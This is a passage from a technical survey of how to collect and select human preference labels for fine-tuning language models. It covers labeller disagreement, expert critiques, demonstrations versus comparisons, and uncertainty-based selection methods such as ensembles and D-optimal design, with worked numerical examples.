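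*RE-PO* (2025) also estimates the reliability of each MultiPref labeller, and reports a larger gain for the same model on the same test, from 36.7% to 41.1%. Both results show that a project should record who gave each label, which takes almost no effort. They don't show that repeated labels are worth buying, because the compared policies used the same dataset. Khetan and colleagues could estimate reliability from single labels using only a record of who gave each one, provided each person had labelled enough items. Huang and colleagues found that their lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very little, so a low score is a weak reason to dismiss someone.

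### When disagreement is not error

All of this assumes that people disagree by mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the causes of disagreement in human preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements had other causes, such as an unclear request or a difference in taste about style. If a prompt does not say how long the answer should be, one labeller may prefer a short response and another a long one without either being mistaken.

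The story comparisons show the same pattern within individuals. One labeller preferred the stories from reasoning models 70% to 80% of the time on most of the rated qualities, while another usually preferred the alternatives. Statistical analysis suggested that the labellers weighted qualities such as engagement differently, but that each did so fairly consistently.

Random error should also be most common when two responses are nearly equal in quality. Jha divided MultiPref's pairs into three groups by the difference in quality between the models that wrote them. Expert and crowdworker majorities differed on 48% of pairs from closely matched models and 51% of pairs from the most unequal models. A model's quality is only a rough guide to the quality of one response, but these similar rates are still hard to explain by random error alone.

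When labellers disagree because their preferences differ, a majority vote records the more common preference and discards the other, rather than recovering a correct answer. Estimating each labeller's reliability can have the same effect, since a labeller with unusual but consistent preferences looks careless. The money is often better spent fixing the prompt or the labelling instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates causes of disagreement that lie in the data, the task and the labellers, and only some of these produce random variation that more labels would average out.

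Adding more labels does not remove systematic errors either. Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to their starting data, and the reward model barely improved. If those labels had been right only 60% of the time, with purely random errors, they would have been worth 480,000 perfect ones by the formula. Either many of the errors were systematic, or the pairs contained little for the reward model to learn. The reward model did keep improving when the team added pairs that had passed the team's checks.

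### Critiques instead of bare scores

A project can also ask an expert to explain a judgement in a written critique. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how far such critiques could reduce the number of responses an expert has to read, using language models in place of human experts. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories and the larger Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for a first experiment in AI alignment research, and Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the expert. The expert wrote a critique of each response and scored it.

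To find out what the expert could achieve without a budget limit, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores for roughly 100,000 responses. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They call this improvement the performance gap and report what share of it each of the other methods recovers.

In the cheapest alternative, a copy of the starting policy, the weaker model, scored responses using the expert's grading prompt, and the policy trained on those scores. The expert's own scores for the responses rose at first, then fell as the policy over-optimized. Stopping training at the peak recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans.

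The main experiments used critiques to improve this weak grader. After some training, the expert critiqued new responses from the current policy, the grader learned from the critiques, and training continued. Ye and Benton tried putting the lessons into the grader's prompt and fine-tuning the grader on the critiques.

| How the grader learned | Gap recovered, stories | Gap recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|
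| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Critiques in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

In the prompt version, a strong model wrote a set of grading rules from only ten critiques, but checking which set of rules best matched the expert took another 800 to 960 expert scores, and detecting over-optimization took 100 more at each check. Scores hardly improved after the first revision of the rules, and for plans the revised grader did no better than the original.

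Fine-tuning was more reliable because it changed the grader itself. For stories, the largest version started with 20,000 critiques and added 10,000 in each round, while the smallest started with 3,000 and added 1,500. At the smallest size, critiques worked as well without scores as with them.

Scores without critiques worked much worse. Ye and Benton trained another grader on as many expert judgements as the largest version used, but kept only the scores. The policy over-optimized within 200 training steps after every update. The missing critiques may not be the only cause, since this grader produced its score directly while the others wrote out their reasoning first.

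They also tested whether some responses were more useful to critique than others. One rule chose responses that the weak grader scored inconsistently across ten attempts. A second chose those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. Neither produced a grader that matched the expert better than one built from randomly chosen responses. Graders built from the same responses differed more from one another than the selection rules did on average. The second rule would not save expert time, because the expert has to judge every candidate first. The test covered only graders that learned through their prompts, and it measured how well they matched the expert, not the quality of the final policy.

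Critiques reduce the number of samples needed, but a person takes longer to write a critique than to give a score. If a critique took ten times as long, a 20-fold reduction in samples would only halve the time people spend giving feedback. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and did not compare critiques with preference labels.

Tamber and colleagues provide some evidence from human labellers. Their 599 labellers gave a written reason with every preference. The team then trained small agents with two kinds of reward. One came from a reward model trained on the preferences and on labels marking which responses leaked information. The other came from a language model that was not fine-tuned, but was given the human labels and written reasons for the same prompt before judging new responses. With Qwen3-8B, the share of responses that neither leaked private information nor left out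 anything important rose from 13.3% to 18.4% with the first reward and to 28.1% with the second. The other two models showed smaller differences in the same direction.

The written reasons probably helped, but the second reward had other advantages. It used human judgements about the specific prompt in question, and it used labels for missing information, which the reward model did not. The language-model judges that measured the result also had human labels in their prompts.

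A simpler way to get more information from each labeller is to show several responses and ask for the best one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends larger sets of responses when human labels are scarce, and smaller sets with more prompts when a language model can label cheaply. Larger sets suit images, which people can compare at a glance. But finding the best of eight long texts by comparing two at a time takes seven comparisons, which could instead have covered seven different prompts.

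### Demonstrations or comparisons

A project can also pay people to write good responses, called demonstrations, and use them for supervised fine-tuning. LIMA (2023) made a strong case for this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, with no preference labels. Human judges rated the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better on 43% of test prompts. Many readers concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the right style and that a small, well-made dataset is enough.

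Later work suggests that 1,000 examples are a good start but that adding more still helps. The 2024 study *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that performance improves with the number of demonstrations following a power law, so each further gain takes much more data than the last. A later paper, *Balancing the Budget*, examines when a project should switch from demonstrations to comparisons.

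Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with budgets of up to 20,000 examples. Demonstrations made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each budget, and preference labels for DPO made up the rest. The summarisation and helpfulness data came from existing human-labelled datasets, and models generated the data for instruction following and school mathematics. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpfulness responses, and automatic tests scored the other two tasks.

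With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, policies usually improved as the share of preference labels rose. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as 20,000, three quarters of them demonstrations, so a poor split could waste most of a budget.

Omitting demonstrations hurt results, especially in mathematics. Without them, DPO started from a model that often answered with a single word or phrase, even when instructed to show step-by-step working. DPO penalises large departures from the starting model, so it made step-by-step working more common but did not teach the required format. Training on demonstrations first, with less than 10% of the budget, fixed most of the problem and improved results on mathematical and similar tests by 15% to 20%. Tasks that were mostly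 about style benefited more gradually.

In these comparisons, a demonstration cost the same as a preference label. Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the price of a demonstration from a fifth of a preference label's to ten times as much. Spending most of the budget on demonstrations was best only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preference labels. The experiments started from models that had not been fine-tuned for conversation. A project that starts from a model that already follows instructions benefits from many earlier demonstrations without paying for them, so it can probably move to preference labels sooner.

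### Correcting a response instead of ranking it

Writing a good response from scratch is slow, and ranking cannot help if every candidate is bad. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a tool that combines writing and ranking. The labeller reads a response until the first wrong token, then picks a replacement from the model's 20 most likely alternatives or types one. The tool deletes everything after that point, and the model continues from the corrected text. The labeller repeats this until the response is good enough. The final version can serve as a demonstration, and each earlier version can be the rejected response in a preference pair.

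In a controlled study, three people worked on 21 image-description prompts using onPanda, ordinary editing of a complete response, and ranking of four responses. Nobody saw the same prompt twice.

| | onPanda | Editing | Ranking four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per prompt | 330 s | 681 s | 336 s |
| Mean time per prompt | 516 s | 711 s | 684 s |
| Prompts with an acceptable response | 100% | 100% | 52% |
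| Preference pairs per prompt | 7.4 | 0.95 | 6 |
| Win rate against the other two methods | 66.7% | 54.8% | 28.6% |

GPT-5.5 judged the win rates. In an anonymised comparison, human judges preferred onPanda's responses to those from ordinary editing alone 54.8% of the time. Ranking failed on almost half the prompts because none of the four responses was acceptable, whereas a labeller with an editing tool could keep editing until a response was acceptable.

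The corrected responses also stayed close to what the model would have written. Yang and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. Perplexity rose by less than 1% with onPanda and by 36% with ordinary editing. This closeness matters for DPO, which works best when the policy could plausibly have produced the winning response.

The number of preference pairs probably overstates onPanda's productivity. All the pairs from one prompt compare versions of the same response that share their opening text, so they are likely to overlap even more than the pairs from one InstructGPT ranking. The three methods also ran in different software, which may explain some of the difference in speed. The study measured the labellers' work and the responses they produced, so a project would still need to train a policy on each kind of data to learn which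 is the better use of an hour of labelling.

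## Estimating where a label would teach the model most

Some pairs teach a model much more than others, although the calculations so far have treated every pair as equally worth labelling. An acquisition score is an estimate of how much a pair would teach the model, made before paying for its label.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

When a reward model gives each of two responses a 50% chance of being preferred, people may be evenly divided. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and no number of further labels will remove it. Alternatively, the model may have been trained on too few similar pairs to predict which response people prefer. This is epistemic uncertainty, which Melikidze and colleagues define as uncertainty from a lack of data, and more labels reduce it.

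A single prediction of 50% looks the same in both cases, but comparing several predictions can distinguish them. For example, a reward model might have three heads, which are small output networks that take the same internal representation of the text as input but started from different random weights. Each head predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first response in a pair.

| Pair | Predictions | Average | Variance from noise | Variance between heads |
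|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.143 | 0.107 |

If the first response is preferred with probability p, the label has variance p(1 − p). Both pairs have an average prediction of 0.5, so their total variance is 0.25. For pair A, each head predicts a variance of 0.25, so all of it is noise. For pair B, the heads predict variances of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.143. The remaining 0.107 is the variance between the three heads' predictions. More labels can reduce only this variance between heads, so we can expect the model to learn only from labels for pair B.

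We can treat the three heads as equally likely theories of what people want. If the labeller picks the first response in pair B, Bayes' rule changes the heads' weights from 1/3 each to 1/15, 5/15 and 9/15, and the average prediction for that pair rises from 0.5 to 0.71. A label on pair A leaves its average prediction at 0.5, whichever response the labeller picks.

Information gain expresses the same idea in bits:

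gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for pair A and 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits for pair B. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses this score to teach robots from comparisons of their movements.

### Predictive entropy of the policy

The simplest score needs no heads and no reward model. Predictive entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses to a prompt. Muldrew and colleagues, who tested it alongside the reward-gap score described earlier, had the policy write N responses to each prompt, added up the log probabilities of the tokens in each response, and averaged the totals:

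entropy ≈ −(1/N) × the sum of log p(y) over the N responses

The prompts with the highest entropy then went to the labeller. A project can use this score before it has any labels, and can rank prompts before choosing a pair of responses for each. However, the score requires generating many responses. With N = 8, scoring one round of 2,048 Reddit posts took 16,384.

The formula sums over tokens, so it gives higher scores to prompts that call for long answers. If the policy gives each token a probability of about one half, a 20-token response contributes 14 to the average and a 200-token response contributes 139. A more basic problem is that entropy measures variety in what the policy writes, which may have little to do with what people prefer. A request for a cat's name has hundreds of good answers, so its entropy is high even if people have little preference among them.

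GPT-4 provided the labels, and the two policies had about 800 million parameters each. At budgets of 128 to 768 labels, selecting by entropy changed the win rate by between −2 and +2 percentage points compared with random sampling, with standard errors of around one point. Muldrew and colleagues recommended using the reward gap without entropy.

Other papers use "entropy" to mean the uncertainty of the predicted label, which is highest when the two responses are nearly tied. Pairs A and B both get the maximum score on this measure, so it cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty either.

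### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

The three-head example is a small ensemble, a group of models trained on the same labels from different starting points. An epistemic neural network generalises this by taking an extra input, called an index. Each value of the index produces a different reward function that is plausible given the labels so far. In an ensemble, the index selects which head to use.

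Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to preference labels for language models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They added ten small heads to Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and kept the model's own weights fixed. Training penalised each head for moving away from its random starting weights, which kept the heads different except where the labels made them agree.

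One of their selection rules, infomax, looks for the pair with the most disagreement:

1. Gemini Nano writes 100 responses to a prompt, which make 4,950 possible pairs.
2. The method draws a head at random 30 times, and each drawn head scores every response.
3. For every pair, it turns each head's two scores into a win probability.
4. It computes the variance of those probabilities and sends the pair with the highest variance to the labeller.

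The paper's variance formula divides by the number of draws minus one, which would give pair B a score of 0.16 instead of 0.107. The ranking of the pairs is the same either way.

Infomax can waste labels on bad responses. If every head gives two responses low scores but the heads disagree about which is worse, infomax may choose that pair, although the label would not help find a good response. Double Thompson sampling avoids most of this waste by nearly always comparing two responses that might be the best one. It draws two heads at random, one after the other, and takes the response each scores highest. If the two responses are the same, it draws again, and after 30 failed attempts it picks the second response at random.

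The simulated labeller was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human preference data. It picked each winner at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, so two labels for the same pair agreed only 62% of the time on average. Each method sent it 32 pairs at a time. To test each method, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts. For each prompt, they kept the response that the method's learned reward model scored highest and measured how often the simulated labeller preferred it to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

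With about 3,000 labels, double Thompson sampling reached the same win rate that random pairs of responses reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The best method without uncertainty estimates, which mostly compared responses with high predicted rewards, also needed many more labels than double Thompson sampling did.

The tenfold saving is so large partly because of the experiment's design. The labeller followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with one fixed score for each response, which matched the heads' assumptions. The same labeller was also the final judge. Test performance depended on accuracy among the best of 100 responses, where double Thompson sampling concentrates its labels. The experiment did not fine-tune a policy, so the result concerns learning a reward model and using it to pick responses. Asghari and colleagues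 used this work as the starting point for a much larger online experiment.

Scoring with ten small heads takes little computation, because the language model processes each response only once and all the heads read the result. Generating the candidates takes more, since the model writes 3,200 responses for every 32 labels. Ensembles of complete reward models need far more computation than small heads, because a project has to train and run every copy. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes several compromises between small heads and full ensembles. One gives each member of the ensemble its own small set of added weights. Another, the Laplace approximation, trains a single model and uses the curvature of its loss to calculate how far its weights could move while still fitting the labels. Zhou and Biyik track the uncertainty in a few directions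 in which the weights can vary. On simulated robot tasks, their method learned from labels at least as efficiently as ensembles and ran much faster.

Heads can also agree when they should not. If the language model's representation does not distinguish a correct proof from a subtly wrong one, none of the heads can either. They may all predict 0.5, making a pair that a mathematician could judge immediately look like pair A. *RewardUQ* found that the underlying model's size and starting point affected results more than other design choices, and that most earlier projects would have done better to start from a model already tuned for scoring responses.

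The opposite error is to count differences between heads that don't affect their predictions. Suppose one head scores two responses at 5 and 4, and another scores them at 1 and 0. The heads differ by four points on each response, but both predict a 73% chance that the first response wins. A project should therefore measure the spread of the reward gaps or win probabilities across heads, not the spread of individual scores. The ensembles in *RewardUQ* reduce the problem during training with a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

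A project can check its uncertainty estimates on labels it already has, either by counting how often the model is confident and wrong or by testing how well it predicts several labels jointly. For pair A, two independent labellers should agree half the time. For pair B, the three heads predict agreement rates of 82%, 50% and 82%, or 71% on average, so the two pairs differ in their joint predictions even though their single predictions are the same. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that one reward model without uncertainty estimates predicted single labels about as well as their ten heads but was much worse at joint predictions.

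### Fisher information and D-optimal design

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several models and see where they differ. Statisticians have long been able to calculate uncertainty directly for simpler models, and their method also works for the last layer of a reward model. That layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of features, the numbers that the rest of the network produces for a prompt and response. The reward gap between two responses is the sum, with the same weights, of the numbers in d, the list of differences between their features.

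Fisher information measures how precisely a set of labels would determine those weights. Each labelled pair adds

p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

where d dᵀ is the table of every number in d multiplied by every other, and p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match and 0.05 for a pair with a 95% favourite, so a pair contributes most when its responses have very different features but similar predicted rewards.

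D-optimal design chooses the pairs that make the determinant of the summed table as large as possible. The determinant is a single number that measures information in all directions. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that raising it shrinks the region where the true weights probably lie.

An example with two features shows why a second, similar pair adds little. The features are how detailed and how formal a response is, and every pair has the same p, so the factor p(1 − p) can be left out. The responses in pair 1 differ only in detail, with d = (1, 0). Pair 2 is nearly the same comparison, with d = (0.9, 0.1), while pair 3 mostly compares formality, with d = (0.1, 0.9). The calculation starts with 0.1 on the diagonal of the table, which represents weak prior knowledge and keeps the determinant above zero.

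After pair 1, the table is

[1.1, 0; 0, 0.1]

and its determinant is 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.11. Adding pair 2 gives [1.91, 0.09; 0.09, 0.11], with a determinant of 1.91 × 0.11 − 0.09² = 0.20. Adding pair 3 instead gives [1.11, 0.09; 0.09, 0.91] and a determinant of 1.00. Inverting each table gives the variance that remains in the two weights:

| Labelled pairs | Determinant | Variance of the detail weight | Variance of the formality weight |
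|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.91 | 10.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 9.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

Labeling pair 2 refines the estimate of a weight that pair 1 already measured, and teaches the model little about formality. Scoring each pair separately would miss this, because pairs 2 and 3 are equally informative on their own.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) tested D-optimal design on reward models for three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, and existing reward models provided the labels. The paper compared eight selection rules, each choosing batches of 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates per round. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by two versions of D-optimal design ranked new responses more accurately than those trained using the other rules, and their results varied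 less between the five random seeds. One version considered only the new batch, while the other also counted the information from earlier labels. Both did better with smaller batches and more frequent retraining.

This experiment did not train a policy either. Its reward model was small and took fixed representations from the language model as input, so retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes. Shen and colleagues say the method depends on those representations being informative. If no feature captures factual accuracy, for example, D-optimal design will collect comparisons that vary in other ways but will not seek variety in accuracy.

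The shortcut for choosing a batch can select redundant pairs. Testing every possible batch would take far too long, so the shortcut starts with the whole pool and calculates, for each pair, how much the determinant would fall if that pair counted slightly less. It then selects the pairs with the largest effect. Two nearly identical pairs have nearly identical effects, so both can enter the batch, even though the second adds little once the first is there.

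Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid this by choosing one pair at a time and updating the table after each choice. They also adapted the design to DPO by treating the policy's last layer as the part to be learned. The next pair is the one with the largest value of

β² p(1 − p) × dᵀ H⁻¹ d

where H is the current table and β is the strength of the DPO penalty. The term dᵀ H⁻¹ d is the estimated variance of the reward gap for that pair, so it plays the same part as the disagreement between heads, but without an ensemble. To save time, their program considers only 256 random candidates for each choice and re-estimates the policy only when the number of labels has doubled.

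The method's strongest result comes from a version called ADPO+, tested on 65,536 simulated preferences built from image features. ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 pairs to match the largest error that random sampling left after 32,768. But it learns from all 65,536 labels before it chooses pairs, so it saves computing time on a dataset that already has labels and does not reduce the number of labels needed. ADPO, the version that collects labels as it goes, was never worse than random sampling on the same measure and beat it at larger budgets.

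The evidence from language models is weaker. Kveton and colleagues selected from 5,000 pairs in the preference dataset Nectar, using its existing labels, and trained Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Phi-3. ADPO was among the three best of five methods on measures of confidence once the budget was large enough, but no method clearly led in how often the policy ranked the two responses correctly. Kveton and colleagues think this is because many of the responses were about equally good. They also point out that random sampling is hard to beat when the features of the pool are spread out evenly, since a random draw then covers most directions.

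### Gradient-based scores

The last layer is only a small part of what fine-tuning changes. ActiveDPO, the method by Lin and colleagues introduced earlier, applies nearly the same calculation to the gradient of the implicit reward, a list of how much the reward would change if each of the policy's parameters changed slightly. Let g be the difference between the gradients of the two responses. The score is

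√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

where V adds up g gᵀ for every pair chosen so far. A pair scores highly if training on it would move the policy in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The method updates V after each choice, including within a batch, so it does not fill a batch with near-duplicates. Unlike D-optimal design, it has no factor for how evenly matched the responses are.

Gradients are also useful before the first DPO update, when every reward gap is still zero, so ActiveDPO doesn't have to choose its first batch at random.

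A complete gradient has one number for each parameter, and V would contain the square of that many. Lin and colleagues first restrict the gradient to LoRA weights, a small set of extra weights that can be trained while the original model stays fixed. This cuts the gradient to 1% to 2% of its full length. They then compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles and distances between gradients. Results were worse with fewer numbers and no better with more. The main remaining computation is a forward and a backward pass through the policy for each candidate response, whereas a reward gap needs only forward passes.

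Lin and colleagues also scale every gradient to the same magnitude before computing the score. Without this step, long responses would tend to score higher. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so each extra token adds to the gradient whether or not it is informative. If the tokens' contributions were unrelated, a 400-token response would have a gradient about twice as large as that of a 100-token response. The paper is inconsistent about this, since its description of the method gives the opposite reason, that longer texts have smaller gradients. That happens when a training loss is averaged over tokens, but the implicit reward is not averaged. Whatever the direction of the bias, scaling improved the results on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. It made little difference on Reddit summaries, which are all of similar length.

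The main experiment used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on those two tasks. In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs. Each method selected 50 pairs, which a reward model trained on human preferences then labelled. Policies trained on ActiveDPO's choices generally wrote responses with higher average rewards than those trained on random pairs, although in one setting the methods had similar rewards by the last round. The same reward model also scored the trained policies, on only 100 test prompts per task, so the result is weak evidence about human preferences. Lin and colleagues expect the selection methods to differ less with larger policies or very noisy data.

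They also tested whether the best data depends on the policy. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different demonstrations, then trained each copy on three sets of preference labels. The set that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. A score based on the policy's own gradients can select labels that suit that policy, but those labels may suit the next model less well. A team that expects to reuse its labels with another model therefore has a reason to draw at least some of them at random.

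## Choosing which prompts to label

An acquisition score can only rank the prompts already in the pool. Improving the pool itself is cheap and needs no estimate of uncertainty.

### Preparing the pool

Prompt pools often contain many repeats. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) worked with 92,858 human-labelled comparisons of Reddit summaries, which covered only about 14,000 distinct posts. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, gives a simple recipe for removing repeats:

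1. Convert every prompt to lower case, strip out spaces and punctuation, and delete exact matches.
2. Turn each remaining prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Group prompts whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 (identical directions score 1), and keep one prompt from each group.

A training set may need a higher similarity threshold for removing near-duplicate prompts than a benchmark does, because similar prompts can need different answers. For example, "How do I stop a nosebleed?" and "How do I stop a nosebleed on blood thinners?" are similar but need different answers.

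The next step is to remove prompts that the labellers cannot judge. For *HelpSteer2*, a dataset from NVIDIA, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 English-speaking labellers in the United States without programming expertise, so the team removed prompts that contained code or were in other languages. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead recruited software engineers to label the code, people with relevant degrees to label the science, and fluent speakers to label 13 languages other than English. These specialist subsets make up 54% of the dataset.

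The project must also decide on the mix of topics. Random sampling matches the pool's mix on average, but it can miss rare topics. If one prompt in 1,000 is about drug interactions, a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the pool into groups and taking a set number of prompts from each. The project could then include 30 prompts about drug interactions.

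Wang, Dong and colleagues took more than 95% of their prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. They sorted these prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across topics. A language model also rated each prompt's complexity on five levels, and the team gave the hardest level twice the weight of the others. They also added prompts for business tasks such as summarising and extracting information, which ShareGPT users were less likely to share.

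Sampling evenly across topics gives an obscure topic as many labeled prompts as a popular one. A team that cares about average performance can correct for this in training. If a topic makes up 5% of use but only 1% of the labels, the team can count each of its labels five times. The team may prefer to keep the extra emphasis on obscure topics that are high-stakes.

Other teams balance different properties. *STAGE* (2026) describes a set of 20,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. A model marked each prompt with the qualities it could test, from a list of 15 that included ethical compliance, and the selection evened out the number of prompts per quality. The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes balancing prompts by subject, complexity and how clear the user's intent is. Labellers disagree less about clear requests.

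The mix of prompts for preference labels can also differ from the mix for demonstrations. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, lists 302,406 prompts from the chat collection WildChat for supervised fine-tuning and 30,248 for DPO. A dataset for following precise instructions supplied 136,833 prompts for fine-tuning and 35,057 for DPO. The DPO data therefore included more prompts from this dataset than from WildChat, although its preference labels came largely from a heuristic instead of people. None of these reports isolates how much the choice of prompts improved the results.

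### The theoretical case against uniform sampling

Das and colleagues proved that sampling prompts uniformly can leave a policy with a serious error. Their proof uses an artificial pool of prompts whose responses vary in two features, called detail and accuracy here. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, each with two possible responses, and people value both features but care more about accuracy. For 9,999 prompts, the responses are equally accurate and the better one is more detailed. For the last prompt, the better response is less detailed but much more accurate.

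Labeling 100 of 10,000 prompts at random will miss the unusual one 99% of the time. Nearly every label favors the more detailed response, so the reward model learns that only detail matters and picks the wrong response to the unusual prompt. With N prompts and T labels, the probability of this error is at least 1 − 2T/N, or 98% here. The chosen response is then log(N − 1), or 9.2 points, worse than the best one. Extra labels don't reduce this gap unless they include the unusual prompt.

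The size of the problem depends on how the project measures performance. Das and colleagues measure the gap on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the gap is only 0.0009 points, so the policy would look almost perfect in an ordinary test. The proof therefore matters most when rare prompts are high-stakes, which is also the reason to reserve places for them.

Their alternative, Active Preference Optimization (APO), repeats four steps:

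1. Fit the reward model's weights to the labels so far.
2. For each prompt, find the pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain.
3. Choose the prompt whose pair has the highest uncertainty.
4. Buy that label and update the uncertainty estimates.

The uncertainty is √(dᵀH⁻¹d), the square root of the variance used in D-optimal design for DPO. In the example, APO would select the unusual prompt first or second, because labeling one ordinary prompt provides information about detail but none about accuracy. Any rule that avoids repeating the same comparison would also select it early.

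Das and colleagues prove an upper bound on APO's worst-case gap that is roughly proportional to √(κ/T), so quadrupling the number of labels, T, halves the bound. Here κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one response beats another. It is 4 if every pair is evenly matched, but about 22,000 if the rewards of two responses could differ by as much as 10. In the artificial pool of 10,000 prompts, κ is about 100 million, so the bound is too loose to explain why APO succeeds there. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* criticises earlier guarantees for being mainly worst-case and not adapting to each problem's difficulty.

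The main proof also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Like D-optimal design, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, but fine-tuning a real model changes its features too. An extension in the paper allows more general reward models.

The experiments used simulated labellers. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier gave the labels, a reward model trained on 250 pairs chosen by APO was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. For the other test, the team used Anthropic's dialogue data to build a training set with 56% near-ties, compared with 43% in the source data. They say random sampling is more likely to do badly in such a setting. The policy trained on APO's pairs beat the one trained on random pairs 60% to 40%. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the responses.

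A newer method chooses all its prompts before buying any labels. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) calculate which errors in the learned weights would most harm the final DPO policy, and favour comparisons that reduce those errors. In one test, GPT-2-large generated two responses to each of 1,000 film-review prompts, and a sentiment classifier provided the reward. At the same distance from the starting model, training on 175 comparisons chosen by the method produced more positive reviews than training on the first 175 in the pool. Han and colleagues caution that their assumptions may hold only approximately for large neural networks.

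### Preference variance

A policy learns little from some prompts, no matter which two responses people compare. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Are you an AI assistant?", to which a model's responses are nearly all the same.

At the start of training, DPO gives every label the same weight and pushes the policy towards the preferred response. If people prefer response A with probability q, the average push towards A is proportional to 2q − 1. This is 0.8 when q is 0.9, but zero when q is 0.5, because half the labels push each way. A single label on an evenly matched pair still moves the policy, but is equally likely to push it towards either response.

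Preference variance measures how far a prompt's response pairs are from being evenly matched. It is the variance of the probability that one response beats another when both come from the policy. The average probability is always 0.5, so the variance can range from 0 to 0.25.

To estimate it, Guo and colleagues had the policy write five responses to each prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each pair's reward gap into a probability, subtracted 0.5, squared the result and averaged over all pairs. For example:

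| Scores of the five responses | Preference variance |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0.08 |
| 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0.12 |
| 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | 0.23 |

The two middle prompts have the same largest reward gap, but more of the pairs in the third row have a clear winner.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most proportional to the cube root of its preference variance. The proof uses the policy's own implicit rewards and leaves out the labels. These rewards are all zero before the first update, so the bound would imply that DPO cannot start learning. A second theorem uses the external reward model's variance but adds error terms. If the policy's implicit reward and the reward model differ by one point on a single response, these terms add at least 2 to the bound, which is eight times the largest possible variance. The experiments are therefore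 better evidence than the proofs.

In the main experiment, the team trained policies on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, the half with the lowest, or a random half. The reward model also supplied the labels. The response it scored highest was the winner, and the one it scored lowest was the loser. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

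| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
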